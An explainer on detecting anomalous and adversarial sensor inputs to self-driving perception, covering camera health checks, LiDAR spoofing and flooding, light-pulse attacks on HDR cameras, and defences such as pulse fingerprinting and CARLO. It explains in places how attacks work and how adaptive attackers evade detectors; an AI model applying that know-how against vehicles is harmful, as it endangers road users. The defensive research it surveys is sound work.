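# Detecting anomalous sensor inputs in AI vision systems, and how this relates to detecting adversarial examples

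## How sensor data reaches a vision model, and what can go wrong with it

Self-driving cars, drones and mobile robots act on data from their sensors. Cameras record light, and LiDAR units time the echoes of laser pulses. Neural networks turn those recordings into a list of nearby objects, and planning software picks a path among them. An anomaly is an input that departs from what the sensor normally delivers or the perception model normally receives. The cause may be mud on a lens, an animal missing from the training data, or a person aiming a laser at the car. Anomaly detectors flag such inputs while the machine is running. A separate body of research deals with adversarial examples, which are inputs that an attacker has changed to make the model give a wrong output, and has produced its own detectors. The inputs that either kind of detector can catch depend on where it sits between the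 physical signal and the machine's controls.

### One camera frame

*SoK* ("systematization of knowledge"; Kühr, Hamad and colleagues, 2024) divides the path of camera data into four layers: the physical scene, the sensor, data preparation and the application. Light passes through the lens and lands on an array of photosensitive elements. These elements cannot distinguish colours, so a colour filter covers the array, most often in the Bayer pattern, in which every 2 × 2 block has one red filter, one blue and two green. A readout circuit then converts the light values into numbers. Many sensors do this line by line, so the top and bottom of a frame are captured at slightly different moments. The chip may also correct defective pixels and merge several exposures of the same scene.

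The raw image then goes to an image signal processor. Its main job is demosaicing, which fills in the two missing colours at each pixel from the neighbouring pixels, so about two thirds of the colour values that reach the network are estimates. Further steps reduce the bit depth, correct colour and tone, remove noise, and crop, scale or compress the picture. *FreqAdapt* (2026), a paper on detecting objects in raw sensor data, notes that errors can build up and information can get lost along this sequence. A check on the finished picture may therefore miss traces that were plain in the raw signal. Software also uses the finished picture to set exposure and gain, so a bright light in one frame can change how the sensor records the next.

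*nuScenes* (Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues, 2019), a driving dataset, contains images from six cameras, each recording 1600 × 900 pixels twelve times a second. One colour frame from one camera is a list of 4.3 million numbers. This list is the *x* in the definitions below.

### One LiDAR sweep

The most common type of LiDAR, according to *Navigating Threats* (2024), measures time of flight directly: it emits a laser pulse and times the reflection. Li and Ibanez-Guzman (2020), in *Lidar for Autonomous Driving*, give the distance as

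$$r = \frac{c\,\Delta t}{2n}$$

where *c* is the speed of light, Δ*t* the delay and *n* the refractive index of the air, which is close to 1. The 2 is there because the pulse travels out and back. A delay of 400 nanoseconds means 60 metres, and an error of one nanosecond moves the point by 15 centimetres. The returning power falls with the square of the distance, fog, rain, snow and dust weaken it further, and strong sunlight or another vehicle's LiDAR can interfere with it.

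A spinning LiDAR fires its beams at fixed vertical angles while it rotates. The readings form a grid called a range image, with one row per beam and one column per direction (32 × 1800 for the unit that Li and Ibanez-Guzman used), and software converts the grid into a cloud of 3D points. Perception software typically waits for a full rotation before it processes anything, as *Streaming Object Detection for 3-D Point Clouds* (2020) describes. The LiDAR in the nuScenes dataset rotates 20 times a second, so a full rotation takes 50 milliseconds. A car travelling at 15 metres a second moves 75 centimetres in that time, so the software has to correct for the car's own motion. Caesar and colleagues triggered each nuScenes camera as the LiDAR swept past the centre of its view, but the cameras took only 12 frames a second, so some sweeps have no matching camera frame.

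Newer platforms deliver much more data. *The Road Ahead in Autonomous Driving* (Schwarzkopf, Immel et al., 2026) describes a research vehicle that records 72.5 megapixels and an average of 906,000 LiDAR points per frame, compared with about 35,000 points in nuScenes. The vehicle records ten frames a second, so a check that inspects every frame must process each one within a tenth of a second to keep up.

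### From the network to the brakes

*Temporal Misalignment Attacks against Multimodal Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a production-style LiDAR system. A neural network processes a top-down view of the point cloud and outputs boxes labelled vehicle, pedestrian or cyclist. A tracker links the boxes across frames with a Kalman filter, which predicts each object's next position and corrects the prediction with the new measurement. In parallel, the LiDAR returns fill an occupancy grid, a map of free and blocked space that the planner uses to avoid collisions. In the usual design, another module predicts where each tracked object will go, the planner computes a trajectory, and a controller turns that into steering and braking.

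Each stage can pass an error on, enlarge it or filter it out. Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *SoK* (a different survey with the same short title), argue from 121 papers that a disturbed measurement matters only if it survives sensor fusion and the later modules and changes what the vehicle does. Their analysis leaves out end-to-end driving models, where one network replaces most of the chain and leaves fewer intermediate results to check. In the modular design, a check can sit at any of these points:

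| Stage | What comes out | What a check can examine |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor | Raw pixel values, echo times and strengths | Blocked, saturated or implausible signal |
| Preprocessing | Colour image, point cloud | How far the input differs from training images |
| Neural network | Internal activations, boxes, class scores | Unusual activations, low confidence |
| Tracking and prediction | Object paths | Impossible motion, disagreement between sensors |
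| Planning and control | Trajectory, braking command | Conflict with a basic safety rule |

Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024) warn in *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* against relying on a network's unadjusted class scores, because the network can be wrong with high confidence.

### Five causes of a bad input

A sensor fault is a defect in the sensor or a blockage of it, with no attacker involved. For example, a block of dead pixels in a camera might cover the part of the image where a pedestrian is crossing.

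Bad weather or light can degrade a sensor's data even when the sensor works as designed. Snow and fog are common examples. A fatal example is the May 2016 crash near Williston, Florida. Karunanayake, Gunawardena and colleagues (2024) write in *Out-of-Distribution Data*, citing the federal accident report, that the vision system of a Tesla in Autopilot mode mistook the white side of a trailer for bright sky. They call the trailer a "natural adversarial example", but it does not meet the definition used here because nobody had altered anything.

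An unfamiliar object can cause the model to make errors even in clear weather with a perfect camera. Ferreira and colleagues cite a model trained on Cityscapes, a street-scene dataset with no class for dogs. When a dog crosses the road, any label the model gives its pixels is therefore wrong. They treat an overturned truck as a separate case because only its position is unfamiliar. Neither noise removal nor a backup sensor helps in such cases.

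A sensor attack interferes with the physical measurement. It is called spoofing when it makes the sensor report content the attacker chose, rather than only blocking the sensor's view. Zhang and colleagues describe an attack in which false LiDAR echoes create a phantom vehicle ahead on an empty stretch of road, causing the real car to brake. A phantom very close to the car would trigger braking directly, but objects nearer than 5 metres are hard to fake against modern sensors and robust detectors. Zhang and colleagues consider a moving phantom at medium range more feasible, provided it persists over many frames, because the prediction module can extrapolate its path and predict a collision.

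The remaining problem is adversarial examples, which can be digital or physical. In a digital attack, the attacker changes pixel values after the camera has recorded them. In a physical attack, the attacker changes the scene. Ferreira and colleagues mention black lines painted on a road so that the model classifies them as a lane, and Kühr and colleagues list stickers that cover a small part of an object. A visible pattern of this kind, confined to one region, is called an adversarial patch. The camera measures a patch correctly because the pattern is physically present, so a check for false measurements won't detect it. False LiDAR echoes, by contrast, may leave traces in the signal.

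Engineers often cannot tell these causes apart from the data alone. *Potential Sources of Sensor Data Anomalies for Autonomous Vehicles* (Zhao, Fang and colleagues, 2024) describes the task as mapping symptoms to sources, and points out that one symptom usually has several possible sources. A white blotch in an image could be low sun, a badly set exposure or a lamp someone is aiming at the lens. The difference matters to engineers because separate standards apply. ISO 26262 covers malfunctioning electronics, ISO 21448 covers systems that work as built but cannot cope with their surroundings, and ISO/SAE 21434 covers cyberattacks.

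### Two definitions

Let *f* be the perception model and *P* the distribution that produced its training data. An input is out-of-distribution (OOD) if it comes from a different distribution *Q*. The shift can be semantic, meaning that new classes appear, or covariate, meaning that known classes look different, as in fog. Karunanayake and colleagues define the ideal detector as a function *g*(*x*) that equals 1 for in-distribution inputs and 0 for all others. Real detectors don't achieve this, partly because distributions have no sharp boundaries, so a single foggy picture may be a rare draw from *P* or a typical draw from *Q*.

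For an adversarial example, start from an input *x* with true label *y* that the model classifies correctly. Then *x*′ is an adversarial example if

$$\|x' - x\|_p \le \varepsilon \quad \text{and} \quad f(x') \ne y.$$

The limit ε keeps the change small enough that the true label stays *y*. With *p* = ∞ it caps the change to any single pixel value, and with *p* = 2 it caps the Euclidean length of the whole change. For a patch, the pixels inside one region may take any value, but those outside must stay the same. Karunanayake and colleagues write the second condition as *f*(*x*′) ≠ *f*(*x*), which is equivalent when the model was right about *x*. When the model was wrong, their version would also count a change that corrects the mistake. For a model that draws boxes, a wrong output can be a missing box, a box where there is no object, or a wrong class.

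Only the second definition mentions *f*. *Anomalous Instance Detection in Deep Learning* (Bulusu, Kailkhura and colleagues, 2020) makes the same distinction between unintentional anomalies, which are independent of the model, and intentional ones, which depend on it. The same altered image can fool one network and leave another unaffected. The definition of OOD does not mention harm. Ferreira and colleagues stress that some OOD inputs are harmless and some in-distribution inputs lead to errors, and they prefer to judge a monitor by how many wrong predictions it catches.

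### Scores, thresholds and error rates

A detector assigns each input a number, the detector score, and raises an alarm when the score crosses a threshold. The ten scores below are made up; higher means more anomalous.

| Frame | Kind | Score | Threshold 0.25 | Threshold 0.50 | Threshold 0.65 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | normal | 0.05 | – | – | – |
| 2 | normal | 0.10 | – | – | – |
| 3 | normal | 0.20 | – | – | – |
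| 4 | anomalous | 0.30 | alarm | – | – |
| 5 | normal | 0.35 | alarm | – | – |
| 6 | anomalous | 0.55 | alarm | alarm | – |
| 7 | normal | 0.60 | alarm | alarm | – |
| 8 | anomalous | 0.70 | alarm | alarm | alarm |
| 9 | anomalous | 0.85 | alarm | alarm | alarm |
| 10 | anomalous | 0.95 | alarm | alarm | alarm |

The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of anomalous or attacked inputs that the detector flags, and the false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of normal inputs that it flags. At a threshold of 0.50, the detector flags four of the five anomalies and one of the five normal frames, so the TPR is 80% and the FPR is 20%. Lowering the threshold to 0.25 raises the TPR to 100% and the FPR to 40%. Raising it to 0.65 reduces the TPR to 60% and the FPR to 0%.

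AUROC measures how well the scores separate the two groups without fixing a threshold. It is the probability that a random anomalous input scores higher than a random normal one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. Five anomalous and five normal frames make 25 pairs. Frame 4 scores higher than three of the normal frames, frame 6 scores higher than four, and the other three anomalous frames score higher than all five. The anomalous frame therefore scores higher in 22 of the 25 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.88. But a vehicle has to run at one threshold, and at ten frames a second even an FPR of 1% means a false alarm every ten seconds on average.

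### Attackers

All these rates depend on who or what produces the anomalous inputs. An oblivious attacker targets the perception model without taking the detector into account. An adaptive attacker knows that a detector is in use and designs the attack to pass it, which in the table would mean lowering frame 10's score from 0.95 to below the threshold while the model's output stays wrong. An attacker may also push the scores of normal frames over the threshold to cause false alarms. An adaptive attacker can have either white-box access, which means full knowledge of the model's parameters, or black-box access, which means seeing only its outputs or nothing at all.

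Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the standard white-box attack. It uses the gradient of the model's loss, a number that grows as the output moves away from the true label. The gradient shows whether raising or lowering each pixel value would increase the loss. PGD moves every value a small step α in that direction, trims any total change that exceeds ε (this is the projection), and repeats: $x_{t+1} = \Pi_\varepsilon\big(x_t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x \mathcal{L}(f(x_t), y))\big)$. On a brightness scale from 0 to 255, with α = 2 and ε = 8, ten steps in the same direction would shift a value by 20, but the projection limits the shift to 8. The same procedure works against a detector whose score has a usable gradient. As Karunanayake and colleagues explain, the attacker then follows the gradient of the OOD score instead of the loss.

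### Two literatures

Research on run-time monitoring grew out of robotics and computer vision. *Run-Time Monitoring of Machine Learning for Robotic Perception* (Rahman, Corke and Dayoub, 2021) traces one line of this research to before the breakthrough of deep learning, when researchers trained a second classifier to predict whether a human pose estimator had failed. Nobody supplies true labels while a robot is operating, so a monitor has to infer failure from indirect signs. When the monitor raises an alarm, the robot can hand control to a human or a simpler system, or switch to a fail-safe mode. This research usually deals with failures caused by weather, wear and unfamiliar inputs.

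Research on adversarial examples grew out of computer security. In the early 2000s, spammers were already adding "good words" to their messages to get them past spam filters. Researchers demonstrated gradient-based attacks on machine-learning models in 2012 and 2013, and on deep networks from 2014. This research assumes that the opponent is a person with a goal, and much of it alters the model's digital input directly, bypassing the sensor.

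Kühr and colleagues reviewed 42 security papers and 35 robustness papers on vehicle cameras and found that researchers in each field knew little about the other's work. The robustness papers covered more of the camera pipeline but largely ignored attackers. This separation is a drawback because robustness techniques can also help against attacks. On the team's test bench, high-dynamic-range imaging, which engineers developed for difficult light, reduced the effect of blinding attacks. Researchers disagree about whether one detector could catch both anomalous and adversarial inputs. Karunanayake and colleagues favour a single mechanism, which they consider simpler to run and maintain. Ferreira and colleagues want dedicated monitors for adversarial inputs, arguing that such inputs are likely to fool generic ones.

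## Checks on the raw sensor signal

The first checks on an input run inside the sensor or on its raw output, before any software interprets the light levels and echo times. Each check computes a simple quantity and compares it with the values a properly working sensor produces. Engineers introduced most of these checks to deal with dirt, wear and interference between neighbouring sensors. Researchers have since tested some of them against deliberate attacks.

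### Camera health

A dead pixel always reads close to zero, and a hot pixel always reads high. Software finds both by comparing each raw value with the median of the nearest pixels under the same colour of filter. A distant headlamp can also make a single pixel stand out, so the software checks whether the outlier stays at the same coordinates while the scene moves. It then replaces the bad value with the median, which works as long as most of the neighbouring pixels work. *Cyberattack Resilience of Autonomous Vehicle Sensor Systems* (2025) describes a much harsher test in the CARLA driving simulator, where random black and white values replaced 80% of the pixels. An anomaly detector trained on undisturbed data separated normal from attacked input with over 95% accuracy and under 5% false positives. Filtering the images was much less successful, and attacks on the colour and depth images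 still made the car's trajectory drift by 30–45%. With 80% of the pixels replaced, a block of 3 × 3 pixels contains fewer than two undamaged values on average, so its median is often black or white.

A saturation check measures the share of pixels at the highest value the sensor can output, which is 4,095 in a 12-bit image. A light-sensitive material can release only a limited number of charge carriers, so beyond a certain brightness the output stops rising (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026, *Understanding the Fundamentals and Implications of Sensor Out-of-band Vulnerabilities*). Both a lamp aimed at the lens and the bright far end of a tunnel can saturate pixels. The check works best on raw values because later tone correction can turn saturated pixels an ordinary light grey.

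Blur checks often use the variance of the Laplacian. The Laplacian compares the brightness *I* of each pixel with that of its four neighbours:

$$L(x,y) = I(x+1,y) + I(x-1,y) + I(x,y+1) + I(x,y-1) - 4I(x,y)$$

The Laplacian is large at sharp edges and near zero where brightness changes evenly, so blur lowers its variance over the image. For example, in a single row of pixels that reads 40, 40, 40, 40, 200, 200, 200, 200, the Laplacian, computed with two neighbours instead of four, is 160 and −160 at the edge and zero elsewhere. Its variance over the six inner pixels is about 8,530. If blur stretches the edge to 40, 40, 80, 120, 160, 200, 200, 200, the variance falls to about 530. A sharp picture of fog or a blank wall also has low variance. Noise raises the variance, so a blurred but grainy night image can pass the check. In two dimensions, independent noise with a standard deviation of 5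 brightness levels adds 20 × 5² = 500.

Dirt on the lens stays in place while the scene moves. Software can look for it by dividing the image into tiles and measuring how much the brightness of each tile varies over several seconds of driving. A tile covered in mud hardly varies, but neither does a tile that shows clear sky or the car's bonnet, and at a red light the whole image may stand still. Water is harder to find than mud because a drop acts as a small lens, so the image seen through it is distorted but still moves.

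An exposure check divides the raw brightness by the exposure time and the gain to estimate the scene's brightness. The estimate should change smoothly from frame to frame, although a tunnel entrance or a flash of lightning can make it jump.

Frame timing is the simplest of these checks. A camera that records twelve frames a second should deliver one every 83 milliseconds, so a gap of 167 milliseconds can mean a frame is missing. However, a busy data connection can delay intact frames, and a wrong clock can make late frames look on time. A frame counter reveals lost frames, and a checksum reveals damaged data. Two identical frames suggest a frozen camera, since sensor noise makes real frames differ slightly even when nothing moves.

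### Pulsed light, sound and radio waves

Many cameras build each frame from several exposures of different lengths, a technique called temporal high dynamic range (HDR). Short exposures preserve detail in bright areas, and long ones preserve it in shadows. Combining them works only if the lighting stays the same throughout. In *Lights, Camera, Attack*, Domeke, Kühr and colleagues (2026) broke that condition with pulses of light that reached some exposures more than others. They did not need to know how the camera combines its exposures.

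The results varied widely across eight camera platforms. The pulses made 50.0% of frames from an iPhone 16 Pro and 33.7% of frames from a Wyze security camera at least 80% darker than steady light from the same source did. Other cameras produced brighter pictures or lost contrast in only part of the frame. The Wyze results show most clearly that the timing of the light matters more than its brightness. The camera's median brightness was 68.2 under steady light and 81.5 under flashes at random frequencies, but only 9.0 under the attack, which was darker than the 11.2 measured in the dark scene with the light off.

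The team also tested a comma 3X, a driver-assistance device that runs the OpenPilot software, in a parked car. With an object in front of the car, the display normally showed a red blocked path. During the attack it showed no path, and 23.0% of frames had severe darkening around a traffic cone. The conditions favoured the attacker, because the source was close to the camera and directly in front of it. In separate tests on the iPhone, the median brightness change was about 60 units in darkness and about 5 under indoor lighting. A camera without HDR also produced severe darkening in 27–30% of frames, so HDR fusion is not the only cause.

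The Wyze camera has its own low-visibility check. The attack triggered this check in all ten trials, while steady light and random flashing never did. The camera then switched on its spotlight or infrared lamp, a response meant for nightfall rather than an attack.

It is better to check the separate exposures before the camera fuses them. If they last 1, 4 and 16 milliseconds, a surface that measures 10 in the first should measure 40 and 160 in the others, and a flash during the third would break that pattern. Domeke and colleagues built a check on this principle that compares each exposure's brightness with a clean or recent reference and leaves out any exposure that deviates too far. In 756 simulated night-time cases, it rejected the corrupted exposure every time and never rejected a clean one. The median brightness error in the final image fell from 60.46% to 12.60%.

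That perfect score comes from an easy test, in which every case had three exposures and the corruption was always in the longest. The check has to run inside the camera because commercial cameras do not give outside software access to their separate exposures. The unoptimised prototype added about 109 milliseconds per frame, which is too slow for a vehicle that records ten frames a second. Domeke and colleagues suggest shifting the exposure times at random so that an attacker cannot repeat the same overlap, but they did not test this.

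Sound and radio waves can also interfere with the camera's electronics. Xiao and colleagues describe how sound near a motion sensor's resonant frequency makes its mechanical parts vibrate, so the sensor registers movement that did not happen. A camera that uses the sensor for image stabilisation then corrects for this false movement and blurs the image. Radio waves can enter through wires that act as unintended antennas, producing a voltage that mixes with the image signal.

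*AD2* (Sahu, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) simulated both effects in CARLA, along with a digital attack that added ghost objects through small pixel changes, and tested them on two driving agents, Transfuser and Interfuser. The driving score, which combines route completion with penalties for infractions, fell by up to 99%. The signal checks above would probably detect only some of these attacks. Blur from sound lowers the variance of the Laplacian, but so does ordinary motion blur. A checksum can reveal radio interference on the cable from camera to computer, but not interference that alters the voltages before the sensor converts them into numbers, because the checksum is then computed from the corrupted values. The ghost objects are adversarial examples and leave no trace in the sensor.

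Sahu and colleagues propose a broader detector, a small attention-based neural network that uses several cameras and looks for inconsistencies across the image and over time. They report that it detects attacks better and runs more efficiently than existing approaches. All of this evidence comes from a simulator, so real sound and radio waves may leave different traces from the ones the detector was trained on.

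### How false echoes add and remove points

After each laser pulse, a LiDAR records the returning light for a short time and treats a peak in that signal as the echo. A false pulse can register as the echo if it has the right wavelength, arrives within the recording time and is stronger than the real echo. For example, the real echo from a car 30 metres away arrives after 200 nanoseconds. A stronger false pulse arriving after 80 nanoseconds moves the measured point to 12 metres. The LiDAR takes the point's direction from its own beam, so an attacker can change only the distance.

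If enough displaced points form the shape of a car, the perception software detects a car that isn't there. Moving points away from a real car can make it disappear from the software's view. An attacker can scatter the points at random distances or move them so close to the LiDAR that they fall below its minimum range, where most units discard measurements as unreliable. Removal is hard to notice because a LiDAR treats a missing echo as empty space. *A Survey on Adversarial Robustness of LiDAR-based Machine Learning Perception* (Kim and Kaur, 2024) lists several harmless reasons for a missing echo: the surface absorbed the light, the material was transparent, or the object was out of range. A check that counts missing echoes would therefore also raise false alarms on an open road.

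An attacker who wants false points to form a chosen shape must predict when the LiDAR will fire next. Researchers call this synchronised spoofing. Flooding the LiDAR with pulses requires no prediction, but the false points land at random distances. Flooding still works as jamming because it hides real objects.

### Randomised timing and pulse fingerprints

Before 2023, nearly all research on LiDAR spoofing used a single sensor model, the VLP-16. Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues studied nine models in *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen* (2023). On the VLP-16 they injected more than 6,000 false points, compared with about ten in the first synchronised attacks and 200 in later ones. Individual points were about 10 centimetres off within a frame, and the whole injected shape shifted by about 35 centimetres between frames. A convincing car directly ahead needs about 2,000 points, so they could draw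 the whole car, whereas earlier attackers had to exploit weaknesses in the object detector to make a few points pass for one. Later checks on the shape of the point cloud therefore cannot rely on phantoms being sparse.

Newer LiDARs have two features that interfere with synchronised spoofing, although manufacturers added them to stop neighbouring LiDARs from disturbing one another. Timing randomisation varies the interval between pulses unpredictably. If the attacker misjudges the firing time by 100 nanoseconds, the false point lands 15 metres from its intended position. Pulse fingerprinting gives the pulses a recognisable pattern, and the LiDAR ignores echoes without it. The XT32, the only model in the study with this feature, sends two pulses per measurement and probably uses the gap between them as the fingerprint.

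Sato and colleagues report point-level results for seven of the nine models. Each percentage in this table is the share of points the attack changed within the sector it reached.

| LiDAR | Protection | False points injected | Real points removed by flooding |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLP-16 | none | 6,523 (98.5%) | 5,358 (78.1%) |
| VLP-32c | none, but fires two lasers at once | 9,711 (82.9%) | 8,778 (72.2%) |
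| OS1-32 | timing randomisation | 28 (43.8%) | 28 (43.8%) |
| Helios | timing randomisation | 3,203 (19.4%) | 4,108 (24.8%) |
| Horizon | timing randomisation | 19,182 (79.9%) | about 19,200 (79.9%) |
| L515 | timing randomisation | 321 (0.1%) | about 206,000 (91.3%) |
| XT32 | fingerprinting | 113 (2.1%) | 113 (2.1%) |

The low figures for the OS1-32 are weak evidence that it is well protected, because the team had no laser of the matching wavelength. The attacker could choose the pattern of false points only on the VLP-16. On the VLP-32c, each false pulse reached two receivers at once and produced two points at the same distance. On the newer models, the false points landed at random. This randomness did little to protect the L515 against flooding, which produced hardly any false points but removed over 90% of the real ones.

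To estimate the effect on object detection, Sato and colleagues placed phantom cars in recorded scenes and added the position errors they had measured. They counted an attack as successful if any detected box overlapped the phantom. Without randomisation, 80–100% of attacks succeeded against five detectors trained on the KITTI driving dataset. With randomisation, the average for each detector fell to 16–34%, but results varied greatly with the training data. The average for PointPillars, a common LiDAR detector, was 10% after training on data from Baidu's Apollo driving system, 90% after training on the Lyft dataset and 100% after training on nuScenes. The last two versions can report a vehicle from as few as ten points, so they still detect a badly scattered phantom. The same sensitivity makes them better at detecting a real car after an attacker has removed most of its points.

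Two details weaken the case for randomisation. Sato and colleagues recommend as much randomisation as possible, but in their results for PointPillars trained on KITTI, the attack succeeded in 2% of cases with the smallest random spread and 60% with the largest. The spreads they list in metres are also about twice what the time-of-flight formula *c*Δ*t*/2 gives for the firing intervals they measured, so the simulations may overstate the protection.

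Fingerprinting had the opposite strengths. It reduced the success of phantoms by only 3% on average, because about 100 false points still matched the fingerprint by chance, and most detectors needed no more than that to report an object. It reduced the success of removal by 63%, because losing 100 points leaves most of a real car intact. The difference was even clearer in a driving simulator, where a car running Baidu's Apollo software approached a sedan at 40 kilometres per hour. When flooding began at least 18 metres before the sedan, the car hit it in all ten trials with the VLP-16, the VLP-32c and the Helios. With the XT32, there was no collision at any distance.

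In a physical test, flooding made five real vehicles undetectable for more than ten seconds, which gives some support to the simulated collisions. But Sato and colleagues did not aim at a moving car, and they could not test the private LiDARs that companies such as Waymo build for their robotaxis.

A more complex fingerprint would let fewer false points through, but it would need more pulses per measurement. Eye-safety limits cap the total laser power, so each of *N* pulses can have only 1/*N* of it, and the range falls to roughly 1/√*N* of its single-pulse value. Using four pulses instead of one would halve the LiDAR's range. Timing randomisation doesn't reduce the range, which is the main reason that Sato and colleagues recommend it.

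### Using the full waveform

With both protections, the LiDAR still chooses a single peak and discards the rest of the recording. A flooding attack has usually succeeded by then, because the strongest peak is most likely one of its pulses. *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation* (Yoshida, Sato and colleagues, 2026) notes that the real echo is still in the recording, only weaker. The paper cites later research in which neither randomisation nor fingerprinting stopped flooding from hiding pedestrians, so the XT32's perfect record in the simulator is not a guarantee.

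The method relies on the same property that spoiled the attacker's aim on the VLP-32c. Many LiDARs fire several lasers at once, and the attacker's beam is wider than the sensor, so it reaches all the receivers together. If one receiver points at a car 30 metres away and another at a wall 45 metres away, their real echoes arrive after 200 and 300 nanoseconds, but a false pulse that arrives after 250 nanoseconds appears at the same moment in both recordings. False pulses are also often stronger and more uniform than real echoes because they come straight from a laser instead of bouncing off a surface.

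Yoshida and colleagues trained a neural network called PULSAR-Net to label each moment of the recording as background, real echo or attack pulse. The software then deletes the attack pulses and looks for the peak again. They used a network because the obvious approach, averaging the simultaneous recordings and subtracting the result, left too many false peaks and weakened the real ones. PULSAR-Net outputs a cleaner signal for the separate network that identifies cars and pedestrians. LiDARs normally discard the full recordings because they contain so much data. A sweep of 32 × 1,800 measurements with 800 time steps each contains 46 million values, compared with 57,600 points in the finished cloud. PULSAR-Net processes about 32 sweeps a second, though on an RTX 5090, one of the fastest consumer graphics cards.

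The team simulated flooding on the KITTI and nuScenes datasets and counted a point as recovered if it was within half a metre of its true position.

| Method | nuScenes, points recovered | KITTI, points recovered |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | about 3% | about 3% |
| Subtracting the average | at most 38% | at most 45% |
| PULSAR-Net, one laser at a time | 68% | 73% |
| PULSAR-Net, four or more lasers at once | 83–87% | 89–90% |

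PULSAR-Net also helped the object detectors, but to different degrees. Without a defence, their accuracy on nuScenes fell to zero. With PULSAR-Net, PointPillars recovered to about 65 out of 100, close to its normal 70, but CenterPoint reached only 59, compared with its normal 73. Performance also depended on the training data, and a version trained on KITTI recovered only 59% of the points on nuScenes.

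A physical test used a sensor, built in collaboration with a LiDAR supplier, that outputs the full waveform. PULSAR-Net was trained only on simulated attacks, but it restored 92% of the vehicles that flooding had erased in static scenes and 73% in driving scenes at up to 30.5 kilometres per hour. These are strong results for real hardware, but the attack was an existing form of flooding and was not designed to get past PULSAR-Net. An attacker cannot easily send separate pulses to each receiver, but might be able to make the pulses weaker and less regular so that they look more like echoes.

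PULSAR-Net repairs data, and Yoshida and colleagues suggest running it only after a simpler detector has flagged an attack. Detecting the attack may be fairly easy. In their tests, flooding left almost no points with a neighbour within five centimetres, and Sato and colleagues describe the same scatter as a "salt-and-pepper" pattern that rarely occurs otherwise. Filters that remove isolated points could not restore the objects, but an unusually high number of isolated points is a useful warning.

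### False content in a normal signal

Fingerprints and waveform checks test whether a pulse came from the LiDAR's own laser, so they don't catch spoofing that uses a mirror to redirect that laser's pulses. *Seeing is Deceiving* (Yahia, Alla and colleagues, 2025) proposes mirrors as a cheap, passive spoofing method. The mirror sends the LiDAR's pulse towards some other object, and the echo returns along the same path. The echo has the correct fingerprint, and random pulse timing doesn't expose the attack because the delay is real. The LiDAR measures the full length of the bent path but places the point straight ahead, as if the beam had passed through the mirror. Shop windows and other reflective surfaces can cause the same error without an attacker.

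Tape over the sensor can have a similar effect. *Hacking self-driving cars by applying patches* (Laskov, 2026) describes a "Perspective-Shift Attack" that researchers from Munich presented at the VehicleSec conference in August 2026. It works on LiDARs and cameras, but the attacker has to touch the car to apply the tape. If the tape bends light without blurring or dimming it, a camera image stays sharp, well exposed and free of blocked areas, so none of the health checks should raise an alarm. A LiDAR would still measure the path length correctly but report the wrong direction. Comparing the view with the sensor's original calibration might reveal the shift, for example if the edge of the bonnet appears in the wrong place.

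Lens scratches are a more ambiguous case. *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* (He, Zhuang et al., 2026) studies them as an attack on how vision systems estimate distance. A check for blur or blockage might detect deep scratches, but a mechanic would have little reason to suspect anything other than wear.

Even injected laser pulses may be easier to detect from their effects than from the raw signal. *D-SLAMSpoof* (Nagata, Koide and colleagues, 2026) injects changing patterns of points to mislead software that uses LiDAR to work out a vehicle's position. The paper's defence estimates the vehicle's movement from its inertial sensors, which measure acceleration and rotation, and compares that estimate with the one from the LiDAR, without examining the pulses.

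## Checks against physics, time and other sensors

A false measurement can look normal in the raw signal but conflict with the vehicle's other measurements. A solid car blocks laser beams, a pedestrian doesn't move as fast as motorway traffic, and an object in the camera image should usually appear in the LiDAR data too. Some checks apply rules like these to the output of the perception software, comparing it with geometry, earlier frames or a second sensor. These checks differ mainly in how much an attacker has to change to pass them.

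### Beams that pass through a solid object

Every LiDAR point carries information about the space in front of it. If a pulse returned from 40 metres away, the first 40 metres along that beam contained only air. Sun, Cao and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving*, used this fact to test each vehicle that a LiDAR detector reports. Their method, CARLO, divides the detected box into cells with 25-centimetre edges and calculates the share of cells that are free:

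$$f = \frac{\text{cells that a beam has crossed}}{\text{all cells in the box}}$$

A box of 4 × 2 × 1.5 metres has 768 cells. A real car returns echoes only from its near surfaces, which hide most of the box, so perhaps 150 cells are free and *f* is 0.20. A phantom made of a few dozen points lets most beams through to the road behind it. If 690 cells are free, *f* is 0.90. On the KITTI dataset, the values of *f* for real and fake vehicles did not overlap, even when the detector's boxes were slightly misplaced.

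Tracing the beams took about 100 milliseconds per vehicle, which is too slow for a crowded road. CARLO therefore starts with a faster measure, the share of points in the object's direction that lie behind the box. Points from the ground make this measure less reliable, so CARLO uses it to decide only the clear cases and traces beams for the rest. This reduced the average time to 8.5 milliseconds per vehicle.

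Sun and colleagues tested CARLO with phantoms 5–8 metres in front of the car. It reduced the strongest attack's success rate on three detectors from over 95% to under 9.5%. It flagged about 95% of the phantoms, and at least 99.5% of its alarms were correct. This precision depends on how many phantoms the test data contain, so it does not give the FPR in ordinary driving. The real cars that CARLO rejected were all at least 40 metres away. CARLO also raised the accuracy of PointPillars on moderately difficult cars from 76.9 to 78.6, because it removed some of the detector's ordinary mistakes.

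The team's own adaptive attack failed. They tried to lower *f* by making the detector draw a smaller box around the phantom, but their attack could only transform all the false points together, which hardly changed the box. They searched only a narrow range of attacks, and later researchers found easier ways to evade CARLO.

In *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion Against Black-Box Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles*, Hallyburton, Liu and colleagues (2021) placed phantoms 30 metres away, where far fewer beams cross each box. The attacks succeeded about as often with CARLO as without it. An attacker could therefore start a phantom at long range and move it closer, and the tracking software would have followed it for many frames before CARLO could reject it. An attacker can also make CARLO discard a real car by adding false points behind it, which look like beams that passed through the car.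 This hid more than 40% of cars at 50 metres in the most favourable setting.

CARLO also depends on phantoms having few points, but Sato and colleagues have since injected thousands of points. *On Data Fabrication in Collaborative Vehicular Perception* (2023) tests fake objects without that weakness, in a setting where vehicles share LiDAR data and one sends forged data. When no beams passed through the fake object, CARLO did little better than random guessing, and the attack still succeeded more than 70% of the time.

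### Shadows and gaps left by removed objects

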